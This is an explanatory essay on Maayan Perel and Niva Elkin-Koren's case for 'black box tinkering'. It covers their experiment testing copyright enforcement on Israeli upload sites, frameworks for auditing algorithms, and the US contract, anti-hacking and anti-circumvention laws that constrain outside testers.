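# Black-box tinkering: Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren's legal case for testing algorithms from outside

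## Why Perel and Elkin-Koren thought disclosure was not enough

Black-box tinkering is a way of investigating a computer system without seeing its code. The investigator gives the system chosen inputs, records the results, and uses them to work out how it behaves. Two Israeli legal scholars, Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren, made the case for the method under that name in a January 2017 essay in the *Florida Law Review*. They wrote about algorithmic enforcement, the software that online platforms use to detect, block or remove content that allegedly breaks the law or the platform's own rules. They argued that the public cannot hold such software to account by reading what its owners publish about it, and should test it instead.

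Perel finished a doctorate on patent law at the University of Pennsylvania in 2014 and now heads the master's programme at Netanya Academic College's law school. At the time of the essay, Elkin-Koren was a law professor at the University of Haifa and directed its Center for Law and Technology. She gave a Nimmer Memorial Lecture on fair use at UCLA around the same time.

### Notices, robots and filters

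Copyright was their test case because platforms automated its enforcement early and on a very large scale. Under the United States' Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a site that hosts uploads avoids liability for users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes the material once a rights holder complains. This process is called notice and takedown. Husovec (2018), in *The Promises of Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement*, explains that rights holders find the infringing material and send the notice, and platforms assess the notice and act on it. A user who thinks the removal was wrong can send a counter-notice asking for the material back.

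Software has since taken over much of the work on both sides. Rights holders run programs that scan the web for signs of infringement, and some of these programs also ask the host site to remove the material, with little or no human involvement. Carpou (2016), in *Robots, Pirates, and the Rise of the Automated Takedown Regime*, calls such a request a "robo-takedown". Platforms that receive notices in bulk process them by machine too. They also have a reason to err towards removal, since they can lose their legal protection by ignoring a valid notice but usually lose very little by honouring a bad one.

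Upload filters do not even require a notice. The best known is Content ID, which Google built for YouTube. Diakopoulos (2013), in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, a guide for journalists, explains that Content ID scans every uploaded video for copyrighted music. If it finds a match, it can remove the video automatically or let the music's owner decide whether to enforce the copyright. The DMCA does not require this filtering. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, discusses automatic filtering under the heading of "DMCA-plus" agreements and grants that it has obvious advantages for platforms and rights holders. He also points out that there is no easy way to weigh the lawful speech that safe harbours make possible against the lawful speech that wrongful takedowns suppress.

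Such lawful speech often depends on fair use, the American doctrine that lets people use copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism, parody or teaching. Courts decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. One video may infringe copyright while another makes fair use of the same twenty seconds of a song, and a filter that only detects the song cannot tell them apart.

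### The 2016 article

Before the essay, Perel and Elkin-Koren published a longer article, *Accountability in Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement* (2016), in the *Stanford Technology Law Review*. It described a shift in who governs. When a platform's software decides that a video infringes copyright and removes it, one private company acts as both police and court. A handful of very large, profit-seeking and possibly biased platforms now hold both powers. Outsiders do not know what triggers the algorithms, how decisions are made, who makes them, or how an affected user might influence them.

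Under Perel and Elkin-Koren's fairly demanding definition of accountability, decision makers have to justify their choices, answer for their actions and take responsibility when they fail. To judge whether algorithmic enforcement meets that standard, they looked at transparency, due process and public oversight. Copyright enforcement by platforms did not meet it. Transparency alone could not be enough, because a person might know a platform's rules in full and still have no fair hearing when the software misapplies them.

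They then mapped the technical, legal and practical barriers to doing better. The algorithms are opaque, and machine learning makes them more so. The law also hinders people who want to learn how algorithms behave, a skill Perel and Elkin-Koren call algorithmic literacy. A University of Haifa project page for related research, *Challenging The Black Box*, also lists the counter-notice among the mechanisms that have failed as a check. Disclosure was still one of the remedies at this stage. In the 2016 article, they look for ways to promote both transparency and public scrutiny, and the project page includes mandatory disclosure and Google's own Transparency Report among the options to examine critically.

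### The case against relying on disclosure

A year later, Perel and Elkin-Koren were much more critical of transparency. *Black Box Tinkering* (2017) concludes that accountability through "traditional, passive observation of publicly available disclosures becomes impossible". Their reasons differ a good deal in strength, and several support only the weaker claim that disclosure falls short.

Perel and Elkin-Koren first argue that companies already publish more than anyone reads, and that enforcement by software adds to the volume because it makes an enormous number of decisions. This is a problem for ordinary users facing a platform's policies, but less of a problem for researchers with a database, who usually want more takedown records. The form of disclosure also matters. Diakopoulos notes that restaurant inspection scores and car safety tests have worked quite well as disclosures, while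 nutrition labels have done little about obesity. The volume argument therefore counts against bulk disclosure to the general public, but leaves open whether a short, well-chosen figure would help. Test results also need someone to summarize them.

Perel and Elkin-Koren also say that the criteria an algorithm applies sit behind "a veil of code that we cannot easily read and comprehend". Most citizens cannot read source code, but they cannot read a company's accounts either, and auditors do that for them. The objection therefore rules out direct public oversight through code but not inspection by experts, who would need a right of access that outsiders generally lacked.

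Many of these systems change as they take in new data, so their behaviour is hard to predict even for someone who has the code. A description that is accurate when published can be wrong a few months later. Even a system that simply matches uploads against a library of reference recordings can give a new result for an old video after someone adds a song to the library. This comes close to showing that publishing the code alone is useless, but it is an argument only against limited disclosure, and other scholars have concluded from it that more should be disclosed. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, agrees that revealing an algorithm's variables and their weights is not enough, and would add further information, including key facts about the training data. Test results go out of date for the same reason, but a tester can run the test again without waiting for the company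 to publish anything.

Perel and Elkin-Koren also point out that the enforcers running the software are mostly private, profit-maximising firms with minimal duties to disclose. This is a fair description of the law at the time, but it doesn't show how useful disclosure would be if a legislature required it. One could as easily conclude that the duties should grow, as Cofone and Strandburg (2026) do. They propose a test for when decision-makers should have to disclose despite objections that disclosure would expose trade secrets or let people game the system. They would look for patterns in the kinds of error a system makes and in how its decisions fall across groups, as signs that its operator is using secrecy to hide bias or carelessness. A company could publish these facts about its system's behaviour without revealing any code.

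The point about private firms does establish a problem of trust. A company with few duties chooses what to reveal, and readers have nothing to check its report against. Outside tests provide that check, which is a good reason to want both disclosure and testing.

The last step, which concerns translating law into code, best supports testing. Fair use is a balancing test, but software needs a cut-off, so somebody at the company has to turn the legal standard into a numerical threshold that nobody outside can see. Suppose a filter removes any video with more than fifteen seconds of matching sound. It would remove a review in which a critic plays twenty seconds of a song to analyze it, but leave up an album that a pirate had cut into ten-second pieces.

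Diakopoulos explains that setting the filter's threshold favours one group over another. A filter set to catch more infringing videos will also flag more fair uses (false positives), while one set to spare fair uses will miss more infringement (false negatives). The choice is therefore a value judgment, even when it looks like an engineering one. Burk, in *Algorithmic Fair Use*, also warns that users can, over time, get used to whatever the machine allows and mistake it for the law.

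Publishing the fifteen-second threshold would end the secrecy, but no disclosure of the rule, however complete or readable, would show how often it disagrees with the law of fair use. The only way to find out is to look at what the filter does to real or realistic videos and compare that with what the law requires. The tester therefore has to know the right legal answer in advance, which is easy for a clip she filmed herself and hard for a borderline parody.

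The premises easily support "insufficient", but they support "impossible" only for some kinds of disclosure, especially source code released to the general public. The essay's subtitle, *Beyond Disclosure in Algorithmic Enforcement*, fits the weaker claim better than the abstract does. A tester also relies on disclosure more than the stronger claim suggests, because without a platform's published rules and complaints procedure, she would hardly know which promises to test.

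### Where tinkering comes from

Perel and Elkin-Koren take the word "tinkering" from Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who started a blog called Freedom to Tinker in 2002. Its masthead defined that freedom as "your freedom to understand, discuss, repair, and modify the technological devices you own". Felten thought of it as more than a property right, because people increasingly deal with the world through such devices, and their relation to the devices shapes their relation to the world. He contrasted it with what he called permission culture, in which the law punishes people for acting without authorisation even if they do no damage.

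People who upload videos to a platform don't own the filter that screens them, so of the freedoms Felten listed, only the freedom to understand and discuss still applies, not the freedom to repair and modify. Without ownership, the argument has to rest on the claim that people are entitled to examine the rules that govern them. This is a political claim, and it is more open to dispute than an owner's right to open something they bought.

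The technique owes more to reverse engineering, which means working out a system's design by examining the system. In the chapter *Reverse Engineering* of his guide, Diakopoulos observes that a black box always has "two little openings", one for inputs and one for outputs. An investigator who varies the inputs enough and watches the outputs can start to build "a theory, or at least a story" of what happens between them. How much the investigator can learn depends on what is visible. The work is easier when an algorithm takes queries over the internet and returns answers. Journalists more often face a harder case, where they have the outputs and can only guess at the inputs, as with New York City's rankings of its teachers. An upload filter is closer to the easy case, since the tester makes the video and can see whether it stays up. If the video disappears, however, the tester can't tell whether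 a program or an employee was responsible.

Diakopoulos calls reverse engineering "complementary" to transparency. He advises reporters to also interview designers and read documents, because those sources can reveal a system's purposes and business rules, which reporters can only infer from input-output tests. Perel and Elkin-Koren contrast testing with disclosure more sharply than he does.

Perel and Elkin-Koren used the phrase "black box tinkering" at least a year before the essay, and probably earlier. Perel's CV lists a talk called "Challenging The Black Box" at the University of Pennsylvania in July 2015. An undated abstract by Perel and Elkin-Koren has the same title and contains the phrase, so 2015 is a reasonable guess for its date. The abstract mentions tinkering only as something that legal barriers prohibit, but by 2017 they were proposing it. The practice may be older than the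 name, since the Copyright Evidence wiki's entry on the essay gives 2013 as the year the researchers collected their data.

### What active testing adds

Unlike a disclosure, which gives a company's account of its conduct, a test produces evidence of the conduct itself. It can also reveal things the company does not know, such as unintended side effects, which Diakopoulos notes may stay hidden even from someone who questions the designers directly. The tester also chooses what to investigate. A platform's report might give the number of videos it removed last year but leave out how many were lawful, which a tester can investigate herself by uploading lawful videos.

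Companies often resist transparency on the ground that people who know how an algorithm works will manipulate it. The Tow Center's summary of *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* lists this as an obstacle to disclosure, alongside trade secrets and complexity. The objection also applies to tinkering, because testing a filter can reveal its threshold, and pirates can run the same tests as professors.

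Perel and Elkin-Koren also valued testing as a form of citizenship. They wanted "active public engagement" in checking automatic enforcement, and recommended tinkering as a method that encourages social activism. On this view, people who test a system that decides what they may say and see take part in overseeing it, which they do not do by reading a transparency report. The argument has some force where the subject is public speech. But by the standard of the 2016 article, a successful test contributes to public oversight without giving a hearing to the user whose video was removed, and it cannot make the platform answer for the removal.

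It is unclear how many people would test algorithms from outside. Perel and Elkin-Koren's own trial, on Israeli video and image sites, required a research team, purpose-made clips and the approval of a university ethics committee.

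## The upload experiment and its place among algorithm audits

Perel and Elkin-Koren tried black-box tinkering on the most popular Israeli sites for sharing videos and images, as part of a larger study of online copyright enforcement in Israel. In *The New Frontiers Of User Rights*, Elkin-Koren (2016) explains that court records were not enough for that study because most disputes never reached a judge. Rights holders filed 687 copyright lawsuits in Israel between 2010 and 2013, and only 40% of those involved the internet. Between July 2011 and December 2013, Google received 7,091 requests to remove Israeli pages from its search results. Outsiders also could not see how local hosting sites handled the complaints they received.

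Israel adopted fair use in its 2007 Copyright Act, but at the time of the study it had no notice-and-takedown statute. Its courts held sites liable for knowingly contributing to users' infringement. Israeli sites therefore had much the same reason as American ones to remove material when in doubt.

### The test files and the procedure

The team prepared nine files. Three were images: a copy of a well-known work with a copyright mark, a lawful image, and a lawful image with a copyright mark. The six videos included two infringing excerpts from the same film, a short lawful clip, a lawful 19-second clip with a copyright mark, and a slideshow of lawful photographs set to infringing music. The last was a home video of a toddler singing 48 seconds of a copyrighted song, which the researchers regarded as clear fair use.

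The researchers acted as both uploader and rights holder in an imaginary dispute. They first tried to upload each file. If the upload failed, they assumed the site had filtered it. If it succeeded, they checked back from time to time, and if the file was still online after 72 hours, they sent the site a notice saying that it was probably hosting infringing material. They then recorded whether the site removed the file and, if so, whether it told the uploader, gave a reason, named the complainant or offered a way to dispute the decision. After two weeks they tried to upload the removed files again to find out whether the site would now recognize them.

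Several of the files make sense only in pairs. *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, Copyright Evidence's wiki entry on the essay, describes one clip with lawful footage and copyrighted music and another with the footage alone. Elkin-Koren's list of files doesn't mention identical footage with and without a song, so the actual clips may have matched less closely, but the wiki's version shows how the design works.

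Suppose a researcher films a street market and uploads the film twice from the same account, once silent and once with a hit song over it. If the site blocks only the version with the song, the song is almost certainly the reason. If it blocks both, the cause must be something else, such as the file format or a new account. If it accepts both, it either has no filter or has one that doesn't detect the song. If it blocks only the silent version, uploads must sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to copyright.

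She then complains about both films. A site that removes only the version with the song has probably checked the complaint in some way, while a site that removes both probably accepts complaints without checking them. A site that leaves both up may have a policy of ignoring complaints, or may not have read this one.

One of the two infringing excerpts came from the original film, which a matching system such as Content ID can recognize, and the other came from an existing copy, which such a system may miss. If a site blocked only the excerpt from the original, pirates could get past its filter by uploading a second-hand copy. Comparing the lawful images with and without a copyright mark could show whether a site removes files because of the mark alone.

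The researchers had ethics approval, and after the study they told the sites that they had run a social science experiment on them. They could hardly have asked for consent beforehand, since a site that expects a test may behave differently. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) observe that many published studies of this kind don't mention telling the subjects even afterwards. They think deception is acceptable only if the knowledge gained is important enough. Their cautionary example is a Columbia business professor who wrote to New York restaurants in 2001, falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued. The Israeli team also sent false complaints, but the lawful files that sites removed as a result were the team's own.

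### What the sites did

Video sites enforced copyright more actively than image sites at every stage, according to Elkin-Koren's account and the Copyright Evidence entry.

| | Video sites | Image sites |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared to filter files at upload | 25% | about 10% |
| Removed infringing files after a notice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Told the uploader about a removal | 100% | 11% |

Sites also removed lawful material. A quarter of the sites that hosted the toddler video took it down after the false complaint, and a third of the image sites removed lawful content. According to IPKat's blog report *TILTing perspectives 2017 first part* (2017), Perel said at a conference in Tilburg in May 2017 that sites had removed both infringing and non-infringing material without any specific standard.

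These results only partly fit the usual account of notice and takedown. Half the video sites and most of the image sites left infringing material up after a complaint, whereas sites driven by fear of liability should have removed nearly everything. Lax enforcement was at least as common as overzealous enforcement, and the two problems call for different remedies.

The toddler video is the most striking evidence of over-removal, but it depends on the researchers' legal judgment. The clip resembles the home video in *Lenz v. Universal*, an American case about toddlers dancing to a Prince song in a kitchen. A federal appeals court held in that case that rights holders must consider fair use before they send a takedown notice, but it did not settle how much of a song such a video may use. The plainly lawful images are safer evidence because no fair use analysis is needed to see that a site should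 have left them up.

### What so small a test can show

Elkin-Koren's account gives percentages but not the number of sites behind them, which may have been very small. One in eight is 12.5%, one in nine is about 11%, and one in ten is 10%, while every figure for video sites is a multiple of 25%. Four video sites and eight to ten image sites could produce all of these results, if the totals varied slightly because some uploads failed, but so could two or three times as many sites. If there were only four video sites, the "25%" that filtered uploads was a single site, and a policy change at one site would have moved the figure to zero or 50%.

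The 11% is especially hard to interpret. Copyright Evidence presents it as the share of image sites that told the uploader after removing something. In that case, at least nine sites must have removed something, and since few did so after a notice, that would imply around 20 image sites in all. If the figure instead covers every image site, most of the sites that told the uploader nothing may not have removed anything. Oddly, more image sites removed lawful content than removed the infringing image, though with numbers this small, the difference could be only two sites.

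The 2013 date in the Copyright Evidence entry is uncertain too. It matches the year the larger study's records end, but Perel's CV at Netanya Academic College shows that she began a postdoctoral position with Elkin-Koren in Haifa only in 2014, after her doctorate in Pennsylvania. She may have joined the project from abroad, or after others had done the uploading. The wiki's editors may also have copied the date from the larger study. 2014 or 2015 seems at least as likely.

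Even a tiny sample can support some conclusions. If one site removes a lawful image after a false complaint, that proves it happens, and different treatment of the same file by two sites shows that a user's chances depend on where she posts it. The experiment can't show how often Israeli sites wrongly remove ordinary people's uploads, because the researchers chose the files and wrote the complaints themselves. It also provides little evidence about less popular sites, because the team didn't sample sites at random but chose them from recommendations on Israeli forums, which an advertising company confirmed.

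A more basic problem is that the experiment may not have measured algorithms at all. An upload might have failed because of a filter, but also because of a file-size limit, a server fault or a moderator who checks new files before they appear. Elkin-Koren writes only that the sites "seemed to employ" filtering. The steps after the notice are even more ambiguous, because an employee reading email could easily have handled the complaints at a small Israeli image site.

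The team recorded response times, which can help show whether software or a person removed a file. A removal within two seconds at three in the morning is almost certainly automated, but a removal after six hours could be either. The distinction may not matter much to an uploader with a grievance, since the site is responsible in both cases, but it matters a good deal for an essay about algorithmic enforcement. The results are good evidence about how hosting sites enforced copyright and weaker evidence about their code.

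### Five ways to audit an algorithm

Researchers already had a general framework for this kind of work when the essay appeared. Sandvig, Hamilton and their co-authors Karrie Karahalios and Cedric Langbort, of the universities of Michigan and Illinois, presented it in May 2014. They started from the audit study, which economists at the US housing department developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination. In a typical version, researchers send employers equally good résumés under the names "Emily" and "Lakisha" and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues wanted to test online platforms in a similar way and described five designs for an algorithm audit.

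In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. The US government set a precedent in 1984, when it required airline reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked. American Airlines had arranged the search results in its system, SABRE, to favour its own flights. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that such disclosure would reveal much about a modern platform. The discussion site Reddit had published much of its ranking code, yet expert programmers disagreed in public about what some of it did. Some resorted to feeding the code data and looking at the results.

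A noninvasive user audit asks people what a platform showed them, or collects their searches and results with their consent. It doesn't disturb the platform, but people misremember, and many won't share records about their health or money. Causes are also hard to identify. If poorer users get worse search results, the reason could be their income, their location or what they typed.

A scraping audit uses a program to send many queries and collect the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this to count the 76,897 film genres in Netflix's recommendation system. The method suits information that is already public, but here too causes are hard to establish, because the researcher doesn't assign different treatments to comparable users.

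In a sock-puppet audit, programs pose as users. Researchers can make two fake accounts identical except for one trait, such as apparent poverty or HIV status, which gives them much better control. But the accounts put false data into the platform, and enough of it could distort the algorithm under study.

A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with people, paid or volunteer. For example, people in many countries might run the same web search and send in what they see. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising of their designs, partly because human testers seemed less likely than automated ones to break anti-hacking law.

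### Where tinkering fits

The Israeli experiment is closest to a sock-puppet audit, since the researchers posed as ordinary users and put invented material into the system. But a sock-puppet audit usually varies who the user appears to be, while Perel and Elkin-Koren varied what the user uploaded. That is a sensible way to test a filter, which mainly examines files, but it would not have detected a site that treated a film studio's uploads more leniently than a teenager's. Scraping could have shown which videos were online, but not what a site would do with a new one or with a complaint about it.

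In another respect the experiment looks more like the old housing audits, which sent testers to many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was. No single landlord mattered much. Sandvig and colleagues expected an algorithm audit to focus on one dominant platform, such as Google, and to need many tests. They warned that researchers working by hand would rarely gather enough data. The warning applies most to personalized systems, where each user may see something different. If a filter treats all uploaders alike, researchers can learn quite a lot about it from nine well-chosen files, especially if they upload each one several times.

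Sandvig and colleagues came first with the general method. They also anticipated part of the essay's argument by arguing that regulation should aim to make platforms auditable rather than transparent. The Israeli uploads may have taken place in 2013, slightly before Sandvig and colleagues' paper, but testers had been probing individual platforms before either group wrote about it. Perel and Elkin-Koren extended the method to copyright filters and takedown notices, where the tester can follow one file from upload to removal and then try to upload it again.

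Perel and Elkin-Koren also cite an example of tinkering outside copyright, an experiment on Chinese censorship by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. For *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), the three opened accounts on Chinese social media sites, posted texts on different subjects and watched which ones the censors let through. The censors tended to block posts about protests and other collective action, but often allowed criticism of the government. Some sites held posts for review before publishing them, while others published first and censored later, much as a hosting site can filter an upload or wait for a complaint.

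This was a much stronger test than the Israeli one. King, Pan and Roberts assigned the content of their posts at random, which made it easier to tell what the censors were reacting to. They also set up their own social media site in China and obtained the censorship software that Chinese firms supply to site operators. This showed them the tools and choices available to an operator, and gave them some evidence of how programs and people divide the work, which they could not have got from posting alone. Their best information about how the censorship system worked therefore came from partial inside access.

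### Watching real takedowns instead

Researchers can also study takedowns without uploading anything. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren did this for the same country, using a random sample of 9,890 requests that Google Search received about Israeli web addresses between May and October 2013. They took the requests from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. In *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement* (2018), they conclude that the procedure is open to misuse and needs legal oversight.

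Copyright Evidence's wiki entry on that article, *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*, gives the main figures. About 66% of the requests had nothing to do with copyright, and many were attempts to remove inaccurate or unflattering material. About 10% of the removals were questionable. No one filed a counter-notice. In 85% of cases, the infringing material was still on the original page after Google removed the link, which suggests that rights holders cared more about search results than about small hosting sites.

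An upload experiment could not have produced any of these figures, because the researchers write the complaints themselves and so can't learn who complains in real life or about what. But an archive of notices has no record of files that a filter blocked at upload, since no one sent notices about them. Researchers using an archive must also judge after the fact whether each removal was justified, often without seeing the material, whereas Perel and Elkin-Koren had prepared every file and knew what was in it. The archive also exists only because companies such as Google choose to share the notices they receive, so this kind of research depends on the disclosure that Perel and Elkin-Koren found inadequate.

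When the material is public, researchers can study takedowns on a large scale by observation alone. Erickson and Kretschmer (2018), in *This Video is Unavailable*, followed 1,839 music parodies on YouTube from January 2012 to December 2016 and found that 32.9% had been subject to takedown. Their sample was far larger than the Israeli team's, and it consisted of videos that real people had made for real audiences. But Erickson and Kretschmer wanted to know what leads rights holders to act, and because YouTube's automated systems are opaque, they often could not tell whether a parody had been removed because of a rights holder's decision or an automatic match. A tester who uploads her own parody and sends her own notice at least knows when the complaint arrived and who made it.

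## The laws and contracts that stand in a tester's way

The last part of Perel and Elkin-Koren's essay deals with the legal risks a tester faces. A tester who opens an account under an invented name, uploads part of someone else's film and then sends a false complaint about it breaks most sites' rules at every step. In the United States, she may also infringe copyright and face a claim for misrepresentation. When Perel and Elkin-Koren wrote, she had some reason to fear a hacking charge as well. Much of the law they discuss in this part is American, although they ran their own experiment on Israeli sites under Israeli law.

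For most of history the law barely touched tinkering, and people could do as they liked if they harmed no one (Samuelson, 2016). In *Freedom to Tinker*, Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, takes the title phrase from Felten and gives it a legal meaning. Her version includes the freedom to investigate things in which one has a "property or other legitimate interest", and to publish what one learns. American trade secrecy law supports much of this, because it treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a manufacturer's secrets. But Samuelson warns that people have less of this freedom when the software runs on a company's own servers and users get only limited access. The words "other legitimate interest" are probably the best legal basis for people who want to test a filter they don't own.

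### Terms of service

A tester normally has to accept a site's terms of service before uploading anything, and Perel and Elkin-Koren thought that a test could easily breach them. Facebook's terms at the time prohibited anything "unlawful, misleading, malicious, or discriminatory", and a test file is misleading by design. Facebook also banned posts that infringed other people's rights, but a copyright test needs an infringing file most. Bans on fake accounts restrict sock-puppet audits, and bans on automated collection restrict scraping audits. Fiesler and colleagues (2020), in *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, read the data collection rules of more than a hundred social media sites and found them ambiguous and inconsistent, so a careful researcher may not know whether she is breaking them.

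Breach of contract is a civil matter, so the platform has to sue, and it can usually recover only its losses, which for nine small files would be close to nothing. Scrapers run a larger risk. In 2024, X, formerly Twitter, added to its terms a charge of $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in a day in breach of those terms. The contract may also specify where disputes are heard. Perel and Elkin-Koren cite a remark that a number of courts have enforced such clauses in click-through agreements, so a foreign researcher might have to defend herself far from home.

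A platform rarely needs to go to court to stop a study, because it can close the tester's account or simply object. When journalists at Gizmodo built a tool for studying Facebook's friend suggestions, Facebook told them that the tool broke its terms because it asked people for their Facebook login details and could make them more vulnerable to phishing. Gizmodo changed the tool. Facebook's concern was reasonable, but it was also using its terms to influence how outsiders studied it.

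Little about this has improved since 2017. *The Platform-Property Paradox* (Guggenberger, 2026) still counts terms of service and anti-hacking law among the legal tools that let platforms exclude outsiders, much as landowners once enclosed common meadows.

### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a federal crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers practically every computer on the internet. Companies can also sue under it, as Ohm notes in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*.

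Breaching a site's terms could count as hacking. The site lets people in on condition that they follow its terms, so a tester who breaks them no longer has permission to use it. When she then watches what the filter does with her file, she obtains information from the site's computer without permission. The Congressional Research Service points out in *From Clickwrap to RAP Sheet* (2020) that such contracts bind nearly everyone who uses a phone, an app or a streaming service. The same reasoning would therefore make criminals of a large part of the population.

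Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the reasoning was sound. Duan's *Hacking Antitrust* (2021) describes the two readings. Under the narrow reading, a person breaks the law only if she has no permission to use the computer at all and gets in by a technical trick or with false credentials. The broad reading also covers a person who has permission but uses information in a way that a contract forbids. In 2008 prosecutors used the broad reading to charge Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, over a false MySpace profile used to torment a teenager. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but the judge threw out the verdict the following year.

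Perel and Elkin-Koren therefore had grounds for warning that tinkering might count as unlawful intrusion, and Perel repeated the warning in Tilburg, according to IPKat. mathbabe's *Reform the CFAA* (2016), a post on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog, went further, suggesting that the journalist Julia Angwin had probably broken the law with her work on software that predicts reoffending. Angwin's team got the scores through a public records request, so the example is a poor one, but it gives a sense of how far people thought the statute might reach. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* explains that a technology team at the think tank limited which products it tested and which findings it published because of the statute.

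Three court cases have since reduced the risk.

**Sandvig v. Barr.** Christian Sandvig, the lead author of the 2014 paper on algorithm audits, was also the lead plaintiff in a suit that the American Civil Liberties Union brought against the US government in 2016. Sandvig and other researchers wanted to test job sites for race and sex discrimination by giving them false information, and argued that the CFAA's threat of punishment violated their right to free speech. In 2020, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. It reasoned that such terms give people too little warning of criminal liability, and that private companies should not get to write criminal law. Since the planned research would not violate the CFAA, the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question. The ruling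 is closely relevant to black-box tinkering, but a district court's decision does not bind other courts. It also concerned sites that anyone could join, not ones that check who is entitled to enter.

A year later, in **Van Buren v. United States**, the Supreme Court took up the disagreement among the appeals courts. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a licence-plate database that he was entitled to use, though not for that purpose. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded authorised access, because a person does so only by entering files or databases that are off limits to her, whatever her motive. The majority described the question as whether the gates are "up or down", and observed that the government's reading would make it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook. But in a footnote it left open whether contracts and policies can close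 a gate, or only technical barriers can, so a platform could still argue that its terms shut out testers altogether.

**hiQ v. LinkedIn.** The analytics firm hiQ used software to collect public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn ordered it to stop. In April 2022, reconsidering the case in light of *Van Buren*, the Ninth Circuit court of appeals held that hiQ had at least raised serious doubts about whether the CFAA applies to pages that anyone can view without logging in. The ruling upheld a temporary order and was not a final decision on the law. It left in place an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which held a company liable for continuing to use password-protected pages after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. But in November 2022 a district judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping, and through contractors who set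 up fake accounts. The parties then agreed on a judgment of $500,000 against hiQ.

The Justice Department also changed its policy in May 2022, telling prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking terms of service, such as by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it.

A small upload test on a site that lets anyone register is therefore unlikely to count as federal hacking today. The legal risk is much higher if the platform tells the tester to stop and she keeps testing behind a login. Even a weak claim can be expensive to fight. A white paper from Columbia University reports that journalists and researchers have changed or abandoned projects for fear of liability.

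### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or offering tools to do so. An ordinary upload probably does neither, because an upload filter controls what goes onto a site, not who can access a work. A tester who submits a clip through the upload page uses the system as its owner built it. Even if she speeds up a song to see whether the filter still recognizes it, she gains no access to music she did not already have.

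Preparing the files can be riskier. The Israeli team used an excerpt from an original film. An American team that copied one from a DVD would have to get around the encryption on the disc. In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), a case about software that does this, a New York judge treated the encryption as an access control and thought it didn't matter whether any infringement followed. Samuelson recounts that an appeals court later required a link to infringement, but another rejected that requirement in 2010. Israeli copyright law had no equivalent of section 1201 at the time of the experiment.

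Perel and Elkin-Koren considered section 1201 mainly in relation to methods designed to "circumvent" protection, and pointed to its exception for encryption research. That exception is very narrow. The researcher must have obtained the protected copy lawfully, must need to break the encryption for the research, and must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. The work must also advance knowledge of encryption or help develop encryption products, which a study of how a filter treats parody would not do. Another exception covers security testing, but it requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, which defeats the purpose of a surprise test.

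Samuelson gives an example of the rules deterring the wrong people. The recording industry invited researchers to try to break protections it was considering for music. Felten and his colleagues succeeded, turned down the $10,000 prize and wrote a paper. The industry threatened to sue them, their university and the conference's programme committee. They withdrew the paper and published it only after they had gone to court and the industry had dropped its objection. Because researchers want to publish, they are easier to find than people who break protections to pirate music.

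Every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing digital locks. The Librarian cannot lift the ban on tools for bypassing them. In 2015, the Librarian granted an exemption for good-faith security research. In a comment for a later round, the digital rights group CDT said that such researchers may need to bypass locks including passwords, encryption and code that hides how a program works.

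In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for a similar exemption for research into bias and trustworthiness in generative AI. Existing protection for security research did not clearly cover researchers looking for racial bias. The Register called the research important but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed that advice. The evidence concerned obstacles such as account suspensions and limits on use. The Register thought these came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them. The Register suggested that Congress and other agencies might be better placed to act.

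The refusal did limited harm, because the reasoning behind it implies that much outside testing of AI systems does not break section 1201 in the first place. But that reasoning is not stated clearly enough for a cautious university lawyer to rely on. The Librarian's next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. The cryptographer Matthew Green and others also challenged the whole section, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. They had support from groups including Public Knowledge (2023), which said that the section undermines people's ownership of the things they buy. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in August 2024, at least as an attack on the law in general.

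### Infringing files and false complaints

Testing a copyright filter requires uploading a file that the filter should catch. The upload copies the work and may publicly display or perform it, and American law reserves these acts for the copyright owner. Perel and Elkin-Koren considered asking owners for permission. Owners have some reason to agree, since they benefit from learning which sites ignore infringement, but they have less reason to help someone show that filters remove too much.

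Without permission, the tester has to rely on fair use. She can argue that she used a short clip for research, took it down soon afterwards and cost the owner no sales. That argument is fairly strong, but it creates a problem for the experiment. If the research purpose makes the upload lawful, the site did nothing wrong by leaving the clip up. The tester would have to say that the site should judge the file as if an ordinary user had uploaded it. If her defence fails, an American court can award up to $150,000 for wilful infringement of a single registered work, even if the owner lost nothing.

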